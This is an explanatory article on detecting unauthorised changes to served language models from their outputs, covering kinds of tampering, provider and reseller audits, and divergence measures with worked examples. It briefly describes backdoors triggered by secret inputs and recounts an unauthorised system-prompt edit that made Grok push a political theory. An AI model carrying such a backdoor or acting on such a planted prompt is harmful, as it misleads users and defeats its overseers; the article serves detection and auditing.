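# Detecting tampering with AI models from their outputs: divergence measures and unseen modifications

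## What it means to detect a changed model from its answers

A large language model is a program that continues text, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most users have no access to the weights and instead send prompts to a company's servers, which return answers. The operator of the servers can retrain, compress or replace the model, or add instructions to every prompt, and the service may look the same to users. Tamper detection from outputs means sending prompts and comparing the answers with the original model's to try to detect such changes.

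The problem comes up in two settings. In one, an owner trains a model and gives it to a cloud host, which serves it to customers. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies tampering in the cloud, where users cannot inspect the model's weights. The owner has a copy of the original and can run any computation on it. In the other, a customer pays for a model by name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that advertises Llama-3.1-405B, a model with 405 billion weights, and has a financial reason to answer with the 70-billion version or a compressed copy. Llama's weights are public, so a customer with enough hardware can run a reference copy. For a proprietary model such as GPT or Claude, the only reference is the developer's own service, and the customer cannot inspect the model there either.

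### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, the token's logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the formula with its usual extra setting, the temperature T:

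$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here z_i is the logit of token i and P(i) is the probability that this token comes next. These probabilities make up the model's output distribution for the prompt. The server draws a token at random from this distribution and adds it to the text, and the network then computes a new distribution for the next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities its tokens had when they were drawn.

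If a model's vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Halving the temperature changes them to 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, and at temperature zero the server always picks the most likely token. If fine-tuning lowers the first logit to 1.9, the first token's probability at temperature 1 falls to 64.3%. A checker who can read exact probabilities can detect the drop immediately. A checker who sees only text has to send the prompt a few thousand times to distinguish a shift of about two percentage points from chance. At temperature zero, that checker cannot detect this change, because the first token is still the most likely and the server still picks it every time.

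### What the checker can see

With black-box access, the checker sees only the output text. With grey-box access, the checker also sees some token probabilities, usually as logprobs (the logarithms of the probabilities at temperature 1) for the few most likely tokens. With white-box access, the checker sees the model's weights.

Providers differ in whether they return logprobs and how many. When Cai and colleagues compared them in March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned logprobs for up to 20 tokens and Hugging Face for five, while Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock returned none. Chauvin and colleagues later tried every endpoint (one model as hosted by one provider) on the marketplace OpenRouter. Of the 710 that responded, 164 (23%) returned logprobs on request. Providers can also reduce access. Several large ones removed or restricted a setting for biasing logits after researchers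 showed that outsiders could use it to reconstruct a model's full output distribution. Grey-box methods therefore depend on the cooperation of the provider being tested, which is a good reason to keep working on black-box methods, even though they get far less information from each query.

### What an operator or attacker can change

Tampering covers any unauthorised change to a deployed model. The main kinds act on different parts of the system:

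| Kind of tampering | What it does to the weights or the input |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Further training on new examples shifts nearly every weight |
| LoRA (low-rank adaptation) | Training freezes the original weights and adds a small correction to some layers, built from two thin matrices |
| Backdoor | An attacker alters weights so that a secret trigger sets off a chosen response, and tries to leave other behaviour alone |
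| Quantization | Rounding stores each weight in fewer bits, for instance 8 in place of 16 |
| Pruning | A share of the weights becomes zero |
| Replacement | Another model, often smaller and cheaper, answers instead |
| Altered system prompt | The weights stay as they were, and the operator puts different instructions ahead of the user's text |

These changes vary widely in size. Chauvin and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and measured how far its weights moved (as the square root of the summed squared differences). One step of full fine-tuning moved them by 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, and one step of LoRA by 4.3 × 10⁻⁹, about 3,000 times less. In their view, this gap explains why every detection method they tried had more trouble with LoRA.

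An operator can also tamper with only some of the traffic. If the original model answers 90% of requests and a substitute answers the rest, a checker sees a weighted average of the two models' output distributions. Each output's probability then differs from the original by a tenth as much as it would under full replacement.

### Integrity fingerprints and ownership fingerprints

The usual tool for detecting a changed model is a fingerprint, but the word has two nearly opposite meanings in this literature. An integrity fingerprint is a set of prompts, stored with the original model's responses and chosen so that a changed model will respond differently. Ideally, any change to the model would alter its responses to these prompts. An ownership fingerprint should still match after the model is changed, because its purpose is to show that one model derives from another.

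Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, survey methods for proving ownership of a model and describe cases where they are needed. In one, an anonymous user uploaded a large model to Hugging Face in January 2024, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal model leaked by an employee of a partner firm. Someone who obtains such a model may fine-tune it, prune it or merge it with another, so Xu and colleagues say a good fingerprint should survive these changes. A fingerprint that is unaffected by fine-tuning can't be used to detect whether a host has fine-tuned a model.

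Integrity fingerprints began with image classifiers, where the checker may see only the label assigned to a picture. *SDBF* (2025) continues this work. It describes two broad aims of tampering, injecting harmful behaviour and saving resources. It looks for "sensitive samples", which are inputs whose labels are likely to flip if the network changes slightly.

Some tools fall between the two meanings. LLMmap, which several of the studies below use or test, identifies which known model a service is running from its answers to a fixed set of queries. The queries are meant to draw similar answers after small changes to a model and different answers after large ones, so LLMmap is better suited to detecting a replaced model than light fine-tuning.

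### False alarms, detections and AUC

An unchanged model can return different answers to the same prompt because sampling is random, and even its logprobs fluctuate between identical requests. Detection is therefore a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the suspect service has the same output distribution as the original on every prompt, and the alternative is that the distributions differ on at least one prompt. The checker uses the answers to compute a score that tends to grow with the difference between the distributions. This score is often an estimate of a divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions are equal. The checker raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

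Suppose a checker scores the unchanged model four times and gets 1, 2, 3 and 5, then scores four tampered versions and gets 4, 6, 7 and 9. If it flags any score above 5.5, the false-alarm rate is zero and the detection rate, or power, is three in four. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 catches all four tampered versions but also flags the unchanged model one time in four. The AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen score from the tampered versions is higher than a randomly chosen score from the unchanged model. The tampered score is higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs, all except 4 against 5, so the AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

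If tampering is rare, even an accurate test can produce mostly false accusations. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, ran LLMmap on endpoints they had set up themselves, so they knew which model was answering. It raised false alarms 3% of the time and caught 95% of substitutions. If a test with those rates were applied to 1,000 services, ten of them dishonest, it would produce about 30 false alarms and nine or ten correct ones, so about three in four accusations would be wrong. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, treat the false-alarm rate as the main safety measure of a test because accusing an honest provider does real damage.

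A correct alarm also does not show what changed. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, note that a black-box comparison cannot distinguish a substitute model from an added search tool or another change in the serving software. They also found that altered settings can trigger an alarm when the model has not changed.

### Undisclosed changes in practice

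The clearest public case of tampering involved no change to the model's weights, according to the company. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone altered the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. xAI said the change was unauthorised and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic (VentureBeat, *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*). Users saw Grok bring up theories of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that whoever made the change had bypassed its code review for prompts (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches*, 2025).

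In February 2025, Grok had also briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, which an xAI co-founder blamed on an employee's unapproved prompt change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). Chauvin and colleagues count a third altered prompt in 2025, which xAI attributed to a bad update. After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts. This helps outsiders review them, but it doesn't prove that the server uses the same text.

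Bugs can change a model's answers as much as an attacker can. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another bug, in the code that selects tokens, sometimes dropped the most probable token. If the misrouting had affected requests independently, a checker sending ten prompts would have had an 8% chance of encountering it at the start and an 83% chance at the peak. But the routing was "sticky", meaning that a user sent to the wrong server tended to stay there, so one checker could have encountered the bug repeatedly while another saw no sign of it. Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand, and that its own evaluations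 had failed to capture the problems users were reporting.

A later case shows that a checker can miss a change by sending its prompts through a different interface from the one users have. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, that capped the length of replies. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but two models scored 3% lower on one of a broader set of evaluations, and the company removed the line four days after shipping it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to this change, to a caching bug, and to a lower default for reasoning effort, which the company had announced in the product. None of the three affected the API, the interface through which programs query the models directly, so a fingerprint sent through the API would have found nothing wrong.

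Resellers, by contrast, have a motive to substitute another model for the one they advertise. They (also known as relays, gateways or shadow APIs) sell access to other companies' models, often at a discount or in countries that the developers do not serve. Zhang and colleagues found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. LLMmap failed to match 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%) to the advertised model. At two resellers, the model sold as "GPT-5" looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

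Some of that 46% may be false alarms. In trials by Fang and colleagues, who were promoting a competing method, LLMmap wrongly flagged 5 of 16 genuine endpoints, far above the 3% rate in the controlled test. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce seven or eight failures. The GLM match is also hard to reconcile with the supposed GPT-5's results on a mathematics competition, which were only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official model's. Other evidence from the same study does not depend on LLMmap. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google but only about 37% through all three resellers, even though LLMmap identified it as the right model each time.

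Other groups have found discrepancies using other methods. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, trained classifiers on answers from official services and applied them to ten resellers. The classifiers identified 97% of official GPT-5 answers as GPT-5, but only 13% of those from one reseller. Another reseller matched the official figure. Fang and colleagues asked about obscure facts that a given model answers consistently, right or wrong, and flagged 7 of 28 endpoints, six of them selling Claude models. They also compared seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The cheaper version failed on five platforms and the more expensive version failed on one, a pattern consistent with deliberate cost-cutting.

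*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent measurement, from November 2026, and covers newer models. The researchers put factual and reasoning questions to 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 and compared their accuracy with that of the official models. Seven of the ten cheap resellers differed on at least one model, against two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few resellers, the gap between the price groups could still be chance (p = 0.07). When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 reseller–model pairs had switched between differing from the official model and not differing. Some discrepancies were too large and too steady to be noise. One cheap reseller's "Opus 5" got 41% of the questions right where the official model got all of them, and the gap was almost the same in the second round.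 Wu and colleagues do not claim to know which model was answering, since hidden instructions, different settings or stored replies could also lower accuracy.

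## Divergences between output distributions and what each responds to

Most of the reseller audits scored answers as right or wrong, or matched them to the known model they resembled. A divergence compares two output distributions token by token, so it can detect a change that doesn't affect accuracy. There are many divergences, and they can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. This matters in practice because each one corresponds to a different question about how hard a change is to detect.

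### Two changes to a four-token distribution

Suppose the original model, given some prompt, chooses among four tokens with probabilities P = (0.90, 0.09, 0.01, 0). Change A moves ten percentage points from the first token to the second, giving (0.80, 0.19, 0.01, 0). Change B moves one percentage point from the first token to the fourth, which the original never produces, giving (0.89, 0.09, 0.01, 0.01).

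A checker who knows all three distributions sends the prompt repeatedly and sees one token each time. To detect change A, the checker can collect 130 answers and raise an alarm if the second token appears 18 times or more. This test has a false-alarm rate of 4.4% and a miss rate of 4.9%. To detect change B, the checker can raise an alarm if the fourth token appears at all. This test never produces a false alarm, and it misses the change with probability 0.99ⁿ after n answers, which falls below 5% at n = 299. More elaborate tests would save only a few answers in either case. At these error rates, detecting change B therefore takes about 2.3 times as many answers as detecting change A.

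### Total variation and the value of one answer

Write Q for the suspect model's distribution. The total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

Total variation (TV) is symmetric and runs from 0, for equal distributions, to 1, for distributions with no token in common. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, prove that when a checker sees a single answer, the largest possible gap between its detection rate and its false-alarm rate is TV. Change A has a TV of 0.10, and the checker achieves this gap by raising an alarm on the second token, which appears 19% of the time after the change and 9% before. Change B has a TV of 0.01.

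By this measure A is ten times as large as B, far from the ratio of 2.3 in the number of queries. The gap arises because TV describes one answer, and the two changes accumulate evidence at different speeds. The best achievable advantage (detection rate minus false-alarm rate) grows as follows:

| Answers collected | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.63 |

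For change B, each answer may contain the fourth token, and seeing it once is enough to detect the change, so the advantage at first grows in proportion to the number of answers. For change A, the original also produces the second token, so the checker has to distinguish a higher count from chance variation. Relative to the signal, that variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers. The TV of a single answer is therefore not enough to calculate the advantage after 100 answers.

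### Kullback-Leibler divergence and long runs of answers

The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It ranges from zero to infinity, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value. For example, it is 0.039 nats from P to change A and 0.048 nats from A to P.

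KL is important because of its role in the best test for telling two known distributions apart. The test adds up ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over the answers and raises an alarm when the total is too low. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm rate misses less often. For change A, the first token adds 0.118 to the total each time it appears, the second subtracts 0.747, and the third makes no difference. On average, the total rises by KL(P‖A) = 0.039 per answer if the model is unchanged and falls by KL(A‖P) = 0.048 per answer if change A has happened.

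Stein's lemma turns this drift into an error rate. If the checker holds the false-alarm rate at some fixed level, the lowest possible miss rate falls roughly as

$$e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}$$

as the number of answers n grows. The reasoning takes two steps. An unchanged model's total settles close to n·KL(P‖Q), so the checker can put the threshold a little below that value and rarely raise a false alarm. And any sequence of answers with a total of τ is e^τ times as likely under the original as under the changed model, so the changed model reaches a total of τ or more with a probability of at most e^−τ.

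Polyanskiy and Wu offer the lemma as a rule of thumb for sample size, in which the number of answers needed is the logarithm of one over the desired miss rate, divided by the KL. For a 5% miss rate this gives 298 answers for change B, which is almost exactly right, but only 77 for change A, which needs about 130. The lemma describes the limit of many answers, and 130 is too few for change A because an unchanged model's total still varies widely, averaging 5.0 with a standard deviation of 2.8. The checker therefore has to set the threshold well below the average to avoid false alarms. Under change B the unchanged model's total hardly fluctuates, so the rule is accurate even with few answers.

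The opposite direction, KL(Q‖P), sets how fast the false-alarm rate can fall when the checker holds the miss rate fixed. For change B it is infinite, because the formula divides 0.01 by a probability of zero. This means that a single appearance of the fourth token proves that the model has changed, so the false-alarm rate can be exactly zero.

For answers of many tokens, the KL between two models' whole answers equals the sum, over token positions, of the average KL between their next-token distributions. The average is over texts that the first model writes. A checker with full access to both models can therefore compute the KL step by step, without listing every possible answer.

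### Squared Hellinger distance and the number of queries

The squared Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities:

$$h^2(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x\left(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\right)^2=1-\sum_x\sqrt{P(x)\,Q(x)}$$

It is symmetric, ranges from 0 to 1, and stays finite when a token appears under only one model. Some texts, including Polyanskiy and Wu's, leave out the factor of one half, which doubles every value. It is 0.0107 for change A and 0.0050 for change B. The ratio of these values is 2.1, close to the ratio of 2.3 for the number of queries.

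Two properties explain the match. One is that the quantity 1 − h² multiplies across independent answers:

$$1-h^2(n\text{ answers})=\left(1-h^2(\text{one answer})\right)^n$$

The other is that h² confines TV to a range:

$$h^2\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}\;\le\;\sqrt{h^2\,(2-h^2)}$$

A checker can therefore compute h² for one answer, raise 1 − h² to the power n, and use the result to bound the TV for n answers, and so the error rates. For change A, a test needs at least 78 answers to bring the sum of its two error rates down to 10%, and 214 are certain to be enough. For change B, the limits are 166 and 459. The actual requirements, about 130 answers for A and 299 for B, fall within these ranges.

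In general, the number of answers needed to tell two known distributions apart is on the order of 1/h², a result that *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) credits to the statistician Lucien Le Cam. In *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) also show how the number depends on the error rate. If both kinds of error matter equally and the target error rate is δ, the number is ln(1/δ)/h², up to a constant factor, when δ and h² are at most 1/8. In the example, multiplying h² by the number of answers gives 1.4 for change A and 1.5 for change B, about half of ln 20.

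The rule is less reliable when one kind of error matters much more than the other. Pensia and colleagues illustrate this with a token that has probability zero under one distribution and a small probability under the other. If tampering adds a token with probability 1%, the checker needs 299 answers for a 5% miss rate. This holds however strict the limit on false alarms, because an unchanged model never produces the token. If tampering removes a token that the original produced 1% of the time, the only evidence is its absence, and an unchanged model can also fail to produce it in a short run. Keeping false alarms below one in a thousand then takes 688 answers. Although h² is the same in both cases, a new token is much more useful evidence than a missing one when the limit on false alarms is strict.

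The rule also fails for checkers who accept a small advantage over guessing. To gain an advantage of ten percentage points, a checker needs one answer for change A and 11 for change B, far from the ratio that h² would give. Pensia and colleagues prove that at such small advantages, two pairs of distributions with the same h² can require very different numbers of samples. *Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model* (2026) also notes this limitation.

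### Jensen-Shannon and chi-squared

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) avoids KL's infinities by comparing each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

Every token either model can produce has a positive probability under M, so both terms are finite. JS is symmetric and runs from 0 to ln 2 (about 0.693 nats), or from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, chose it for comparing models' one-word answers because of these properties. Its square root behaves like an ordinary distance because it also obeys the triangle inequality, as *Jensen–Shannon divergence and the variation distance* notes.

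Suppose someone flips a fair coin to choose between the original and the changed model, then shows the checker one answer from the chosen model. JS is the average amount of information that the answer carries about the coin flip. It is 0.0106 nats (0.015 bits) for change A and 0.0035 nats (0.005 bits) for change B. The ratio of 3.0 is further from the true ratio of queries needed than Hellinger's 2.1. But combining two inequalities in Polyanskiy and Wu's textbook shows that JS, in nats, is between 0.5 and 1.39 times h² for any pair of distributions, so 1/JS also gives the right order of magnitude for the number of queries.

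The chi-squared divergence divides each squared difference by a probability from the reference distribution:

$$\chi^2(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x\frac{(Q(x)-P(x))^2}{P(x)}$$

The chi-squared divergence measures how far a change can shift a score relative to the score's noise. Suppose the checker assigns a number to each token and averages the numbers over the answers. With the best choice of numbers, the change shifts the expected score for one answer by √χ² standard deviations, measured under the original model. For change A, χ²(Q‖P) is 0.122, so the shift is 0.35 standard deviations for one answer and 4.0 for the average of 130 answers. For change B, the divergence is infinite because the fourth token's count is always zero under the original model and so has no noise. Chi-squared is not symmetric. With P and Q swapped, it is 0.065 for change A and 0.010 for change B.

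Pinsker's inequality states that TV is at most √(KL/2), and KL is always at least 2h². If a change has a small KL in either direction, no test can detect it from few samples. A change with a large KL can still be hard to detect, as with change B, which has an infinite KL(Q‖P) but a TV of only 0.01. KL is also at most ln(1 + χ²), so chi-squared is more sensitive than KL to rare tokens.

### Maximum mean discrepancy and the choice of kernel

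The measures so far treat every pair of different tokens as equally different. This becomes a problem for long answers, since two samples of a paragraph from the same model will almost never match exactly. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed into a general test, lets the checker specify which answers count as similar. It is the largest difference in average score between the two distributions that any scoring function from a chosen class can produce. In practice the checker chooses the class by choosing a kernel k, a function that measures the similarity of two answers, and the squared MMD is then

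$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

where x and x′ are independent answers from the original, and y and y′ are independent answers from the suspect. If answers within each group resemble one another more than they resemble answers from the other group, the result is positive. The checker can estimate all three averages from sampled text without knowing a single probability.

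MMD is symmetric, but its upper limit and its response to a new token both depend on the kernel. The simplest choice, the one-hot kernel, is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. The squared MMD is then the sum of the squared differences in probability, which is 0.02 for change A and 0.0002 for change B. A kernel that assigns 100 instead of 1 to a match on the fourth token leaves A at 0.02 and raises B to 0.0101. A kernel that depends only on whether answers are correct could rank B above A, because A's MMD is zero if the first two tokens are both correct answers and the other two are wrong.

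Some kernels are "universal", meaning that the MMD is zero only when the distributions are equal. With other kernels, the MMD can be zero even when the distributions differ. Gretton and colleagues mention a polynomial kernel that cannot distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) apply MMD to language models in *Model Equality Testing*. They note that the one-hot kernel is universal but weak on small samples, because a checker may see no repeated answers. They prefer a kernel, based on Hamming distance, that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token.

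The Hamming kernel compares only the distribution of tokens at each position. Suppose the original model answers a pair of questions "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and the changed model answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. Each position is "yes" half the time under both models, so the Hamming MMD is zero, although the two models never give the same pair of answers. The one-hot kernel would separate them within a few samples.

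### Tokens that only one model produces

All the measures except MMD belong to one family, the f-divergences, which have the form

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x P(x)\,f\!\left(\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\right)$$

for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. For a new token P(x) is zero and the ratio is infinite, so the contribution depends on how steeply f rises at large ratios. If the slope levels off at some value, a new token of probability q adds q times that value. If the slope keeps increasing, as it does for KL and chi-squared, the divergence is infinite.

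| Measure | Range | Symmetric | Added directly by a new token of probability q | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0 to 1 | yes | q/2 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| KL(P‖Q) | 0 to ∞ | no | nothing | 0.039 | 0.010 |
| KL(Q‖P) | 0 to ∞ | no | ∞ | 0.048 | ∞ |
| JS (nats) | 0 to 0.693 | yes | 0.35q | 0.0106 | 0.0035 |
| χ²(Q‖P) | 0 to ∞ | no | ∞ | 0.122 | ∞ |
| Squared Hellinger | 0 to 1 | yes | q/2 | 0.0107 | 0.0050 |
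| MMD², one-hot kernel | 0 to 2 | yes | q² | 0.020 | 0.0002 |

A softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so in theory these infinities never occur. But the finite values that replace them can be just as unhelpful. If the original gave the fourth token a probability of one in a million, KL(Q‖P) for change B would be 0.082. At one in a trillion, it would be 0.22. No checker could distinguish those two probabilities by sampling, yet the KL nearly triples from one to the other. The squared Hellinger distance stays between 0.0049 and 0.0050 in both cases.

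Truncation produces exact zeros. Many servers can restrict sampling to the k most likely tokens and rescale their probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.500, 0.300, 0.101 and 0.099, and a tiny change swaps the last two. The TV between the full distributions is 0.002. If the server samples only from the top three, the change replaces the third token with a different one, so TV rises to 0.11 and KL becomes infinite in both directions. Truncation therefore makes a tiny change much easier to detect, but an infinite KL does not indicate how large the change was.

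Truncated lists of logprobs have the opposite effect. If a provider returns probabilities for only the top two tokens, the checker cannot see the fourth token in change B. It can put all unlisted tokens into one category called "other", whose probability is 0.01 before the change and 0.02 after it. KL(Q‖P) then falls from infinity to 0.0039 and h² from 0.0050 to 0.0009. Merging tokens can never increase an f-divergence (a case of the data-processing inequality), so these figures are lower bounds. Rescaling the two listed probabilities to add up to one is much worse, because it shrinks KL(P‖Q) from 0.010 to 0.000005. Adding up only the listed terms of KL(Q‖P) gives −0.0099, although a true KL divergence is never negative.

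Zeros also appear when the checker estimates probabilities from counts. Suppose 100 answers from each model produce counts of (90, 9, 1, 0) for the original and (89, 9, 1, 1) for the suspect. KL from the suspect to the original is infinite, although the original might well produce the fourth token on its next answer. The usual remedy, smoothing, adds a small constant to every count, but the result then depends on the constant. Adding 1 gives a KL of 0.0038, adding 0.01 gives 0.037, and adding 0.0001 gives 0.082. The problem is worse with real vocabularies. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, so adding 1 to each count would add 128,256 invented observations to the 100 real ones. JS needs no smoothing and comes to 0.0035 on the raw counts.

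Even without zeros, an estimated KL is too high on average. For a distribution over m tokens, the KL from n sampled answers to the true distribution averages about (m − 1)/(2n) nats when the model is unchanged. With the original's three tokens and 100 answers, that is 0.01, as large as the true KL(P‖Q) for change B. The checker therefore can't interpret a raw divergence estimate without knowing what values the unchanged model produces.

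### Which measure suits which change

When the checker knows both distributions and can collect only an answer or two, TV is the right measure, and it ranks prompts higher when probability moves between common tokens. For reliable detection with equal error rates, the squared Hellinger distance (h²) is the best guide to how many queries are needed, whether tampering reshuffles common tokens or adds rare ones. It also works across different prompts, because 1 − h² multiplies over independent answers. A checker choosing among candidate prompts can rank them by h² per query. JS gives nearly the same ranking and is a sound choice for sampled counts.

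KL is more useful when one error has to be extremely rare. KL(P‖Q) determines how many outputs the checker needs to drive the miss rate towards zero. An infinite KL(Q‖P) means the modified model can produce outputs that the original never does. Seeing one of these detects the change without false alarms, provided the original's probability of producing it is truly zero. MMD suits long answers, where exact matches are rare, but the checker has to choose a kernel that is sensitive to the expected change.

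TV matters again if the checker is unsure of the original's exact probabilities. Pensia and colleagues also consider tests in which each distribution is known only to within a TV of ε, and they require ε to be less than half the TV between the two. Otherwise some distribution would fit both hypotheses, and no number of answers could distinguish them. The limit on ε is 0.05 for change A and 0.005 for change B. If ordinary variation between servers could make the original produce the fourth token half a percent of the time, seeing that token would no longer be conclusive evidence of change B.

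All of these recommendations depend on the checker knowing what the tampering did. The rule that detects change A counts the second token, so it can't detect change B, which leaves that token's probability at 0.09. The rule that detects change B never raises an alarm under change A. A checker who applies both rules to the same 299 answers, with a suitable threshold for the count, can catch either change with few false alarms. But if tampering moved probability from the first token to the third, neither rule would detect it.

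## Small changes to the weights: why the prompt matters more than the divergence

The divergences ranked changes A and B differently because both changes were drastic. Change A more than doubled the second token's probability, and change B introduced a token that the original never produced. A short run of fine-tuning usually shifts many probabilities by a small fraction each, and KL, JS, chi-squared and squared Hellinger all rank such changes the same way. The choice among them then makes almost no difference to the checker, whereas a better prompt at a lower temperature can cut the number of queries from tens of thousands to three.

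### The second-order expansion

Suppose tampering adds a small vector D to the model's weights. On some prompt, the probability of token x goes from P(x) to Q(x) = P(x)(1 + u(x)), so u(x) is the token's relative change. An f-divergence averages f(1 + u) over the original distribution, and for small u any smooth f is close to a parabola:

$$f(1+u)\approx f(1)+f'(1)\,u+\tfrac12 f''(1)\,u^2$$

The constant f(1) is zero by definition. The term in u averages to zero because the probabilities add up to one both before and after the change. That leaves the term in u², and the average of u² is the chi-squared divergence. Every smooth f-divergence is therefore close to a fixed multiple of chi-squared when the change is small, as *On the Chi square and higher-order Chi distances for approximating f-divergences* (2013) and *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences* (2015) both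 show. Swapping the two distributions makes no difference at this order, so KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) agree as well.

The relative change u(x) depends on the weights. To a first approximation it is Dᵀg(x), where g(x) is the gradient of ln P(x), a list of how fast the token's log-probability rises with each weight. Squaring this and averaging over tokens gives

$$\sum_x P(x)\,u(x)^2\approx D^{\top}FD,\qquad F=\sum_x P(x)\,g(x)\,g(x)^{\top}$$

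F is the Fisher information matrix for the prompt. It has a row and a column for every weight, and DᵀFD is a single number that measures how strongly the output distribution reacts to the change D. Putting the two steps together,

$$\sum_x P(x)\,f\!\left(\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\right)\approx c\,D^{\top}FD,\qquad c=\tfrac12 f''(1)$$

The constant c is 1/2 for KL, 1/8 for JS and squared Hellinger, and 1 for chi-squared. Texts that scale the divergences differently give different constants. *On power chi expansions of f-divergences* (2019), for instance, rescales every f so that c is always 1/2.

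Change A is too large for the approximation, but a version one tenth the size, which moves one percentage point from the first token to the second, comes close. The table divides each divergence by χ²(Q‖P):

| Measure | Change A | A at one tenth the size | Limit for tiny changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(P‖Q) | 0.317 | 0.469 | 0.5 |
| KL(Q‖P) | 0.391 | 0.484 | 0.5 |
| JS | 0.087 | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.088 | 0.119 | 0.125 |
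| χ²(P‖Q) | 0.533 | 0.910 | 1 |

If a small change produces three times as much KL on one prompt as on another, it also produces about three times as much JS, chi-squared and squared Hellinger. A checker who ranks prompts by any of these measures gets the same order.

### Total variation and MMD

TV adds up absolute values, so it isn't smooth, and it grows in proportion to the change instead of its square. Shrinking change A tenfold divides TV by 10 and chi-squared by 100. TV can also rank small changes differently from the other divergences. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Moving 0.001 from the first token to either the second or the third gives a TV of 0.001. But chi-squared is about eight times as large when the third token gains, and a checker needs only about an eighth as many answers to detect that change, because the third token is rare and its count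 varies less by chance.

Squared MMD also grows with the square of a small change, but with a different matrix in place of F. *Statistical Inference for Generative Models with Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Briol, Barp and colleagues, 2019) derives this matrix and shows that it depends on the kernel. For single tokens, Fisher information divides each token's squared shift by the token's probability, while the one-hot kernel counts all squared shifts equally, so both of the changes just described have the same MMD. A kernel that assigns 1/P(x) to a match on token x would make squared MMD equal chi-squared exactly. A checker who uses MMD therefore still has to choose a kernel, even for tiny changes.

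### When the expansion fails

The approximation requires every token's relative change to be small. Change A fails this condition because the second token's probability rises by 111%. DᵀFD would overstate KL(P‖Q) by more than half.

The expansion fails when tampering adds a token that previously had zero probability. If the new token has probability q, the squared Hellinger distance grows in proportion to q, not q². In practice, the expansion also fails for tokens that started with tiny but positive probabilities. A rise from one in a million to one in a hundred is a relative change of almost 10,000, which is far too large for a quadratic approximation. Truncated sampling has the same effect when a minute change in the weights moves a new token into the list of tokens that can be sampled.

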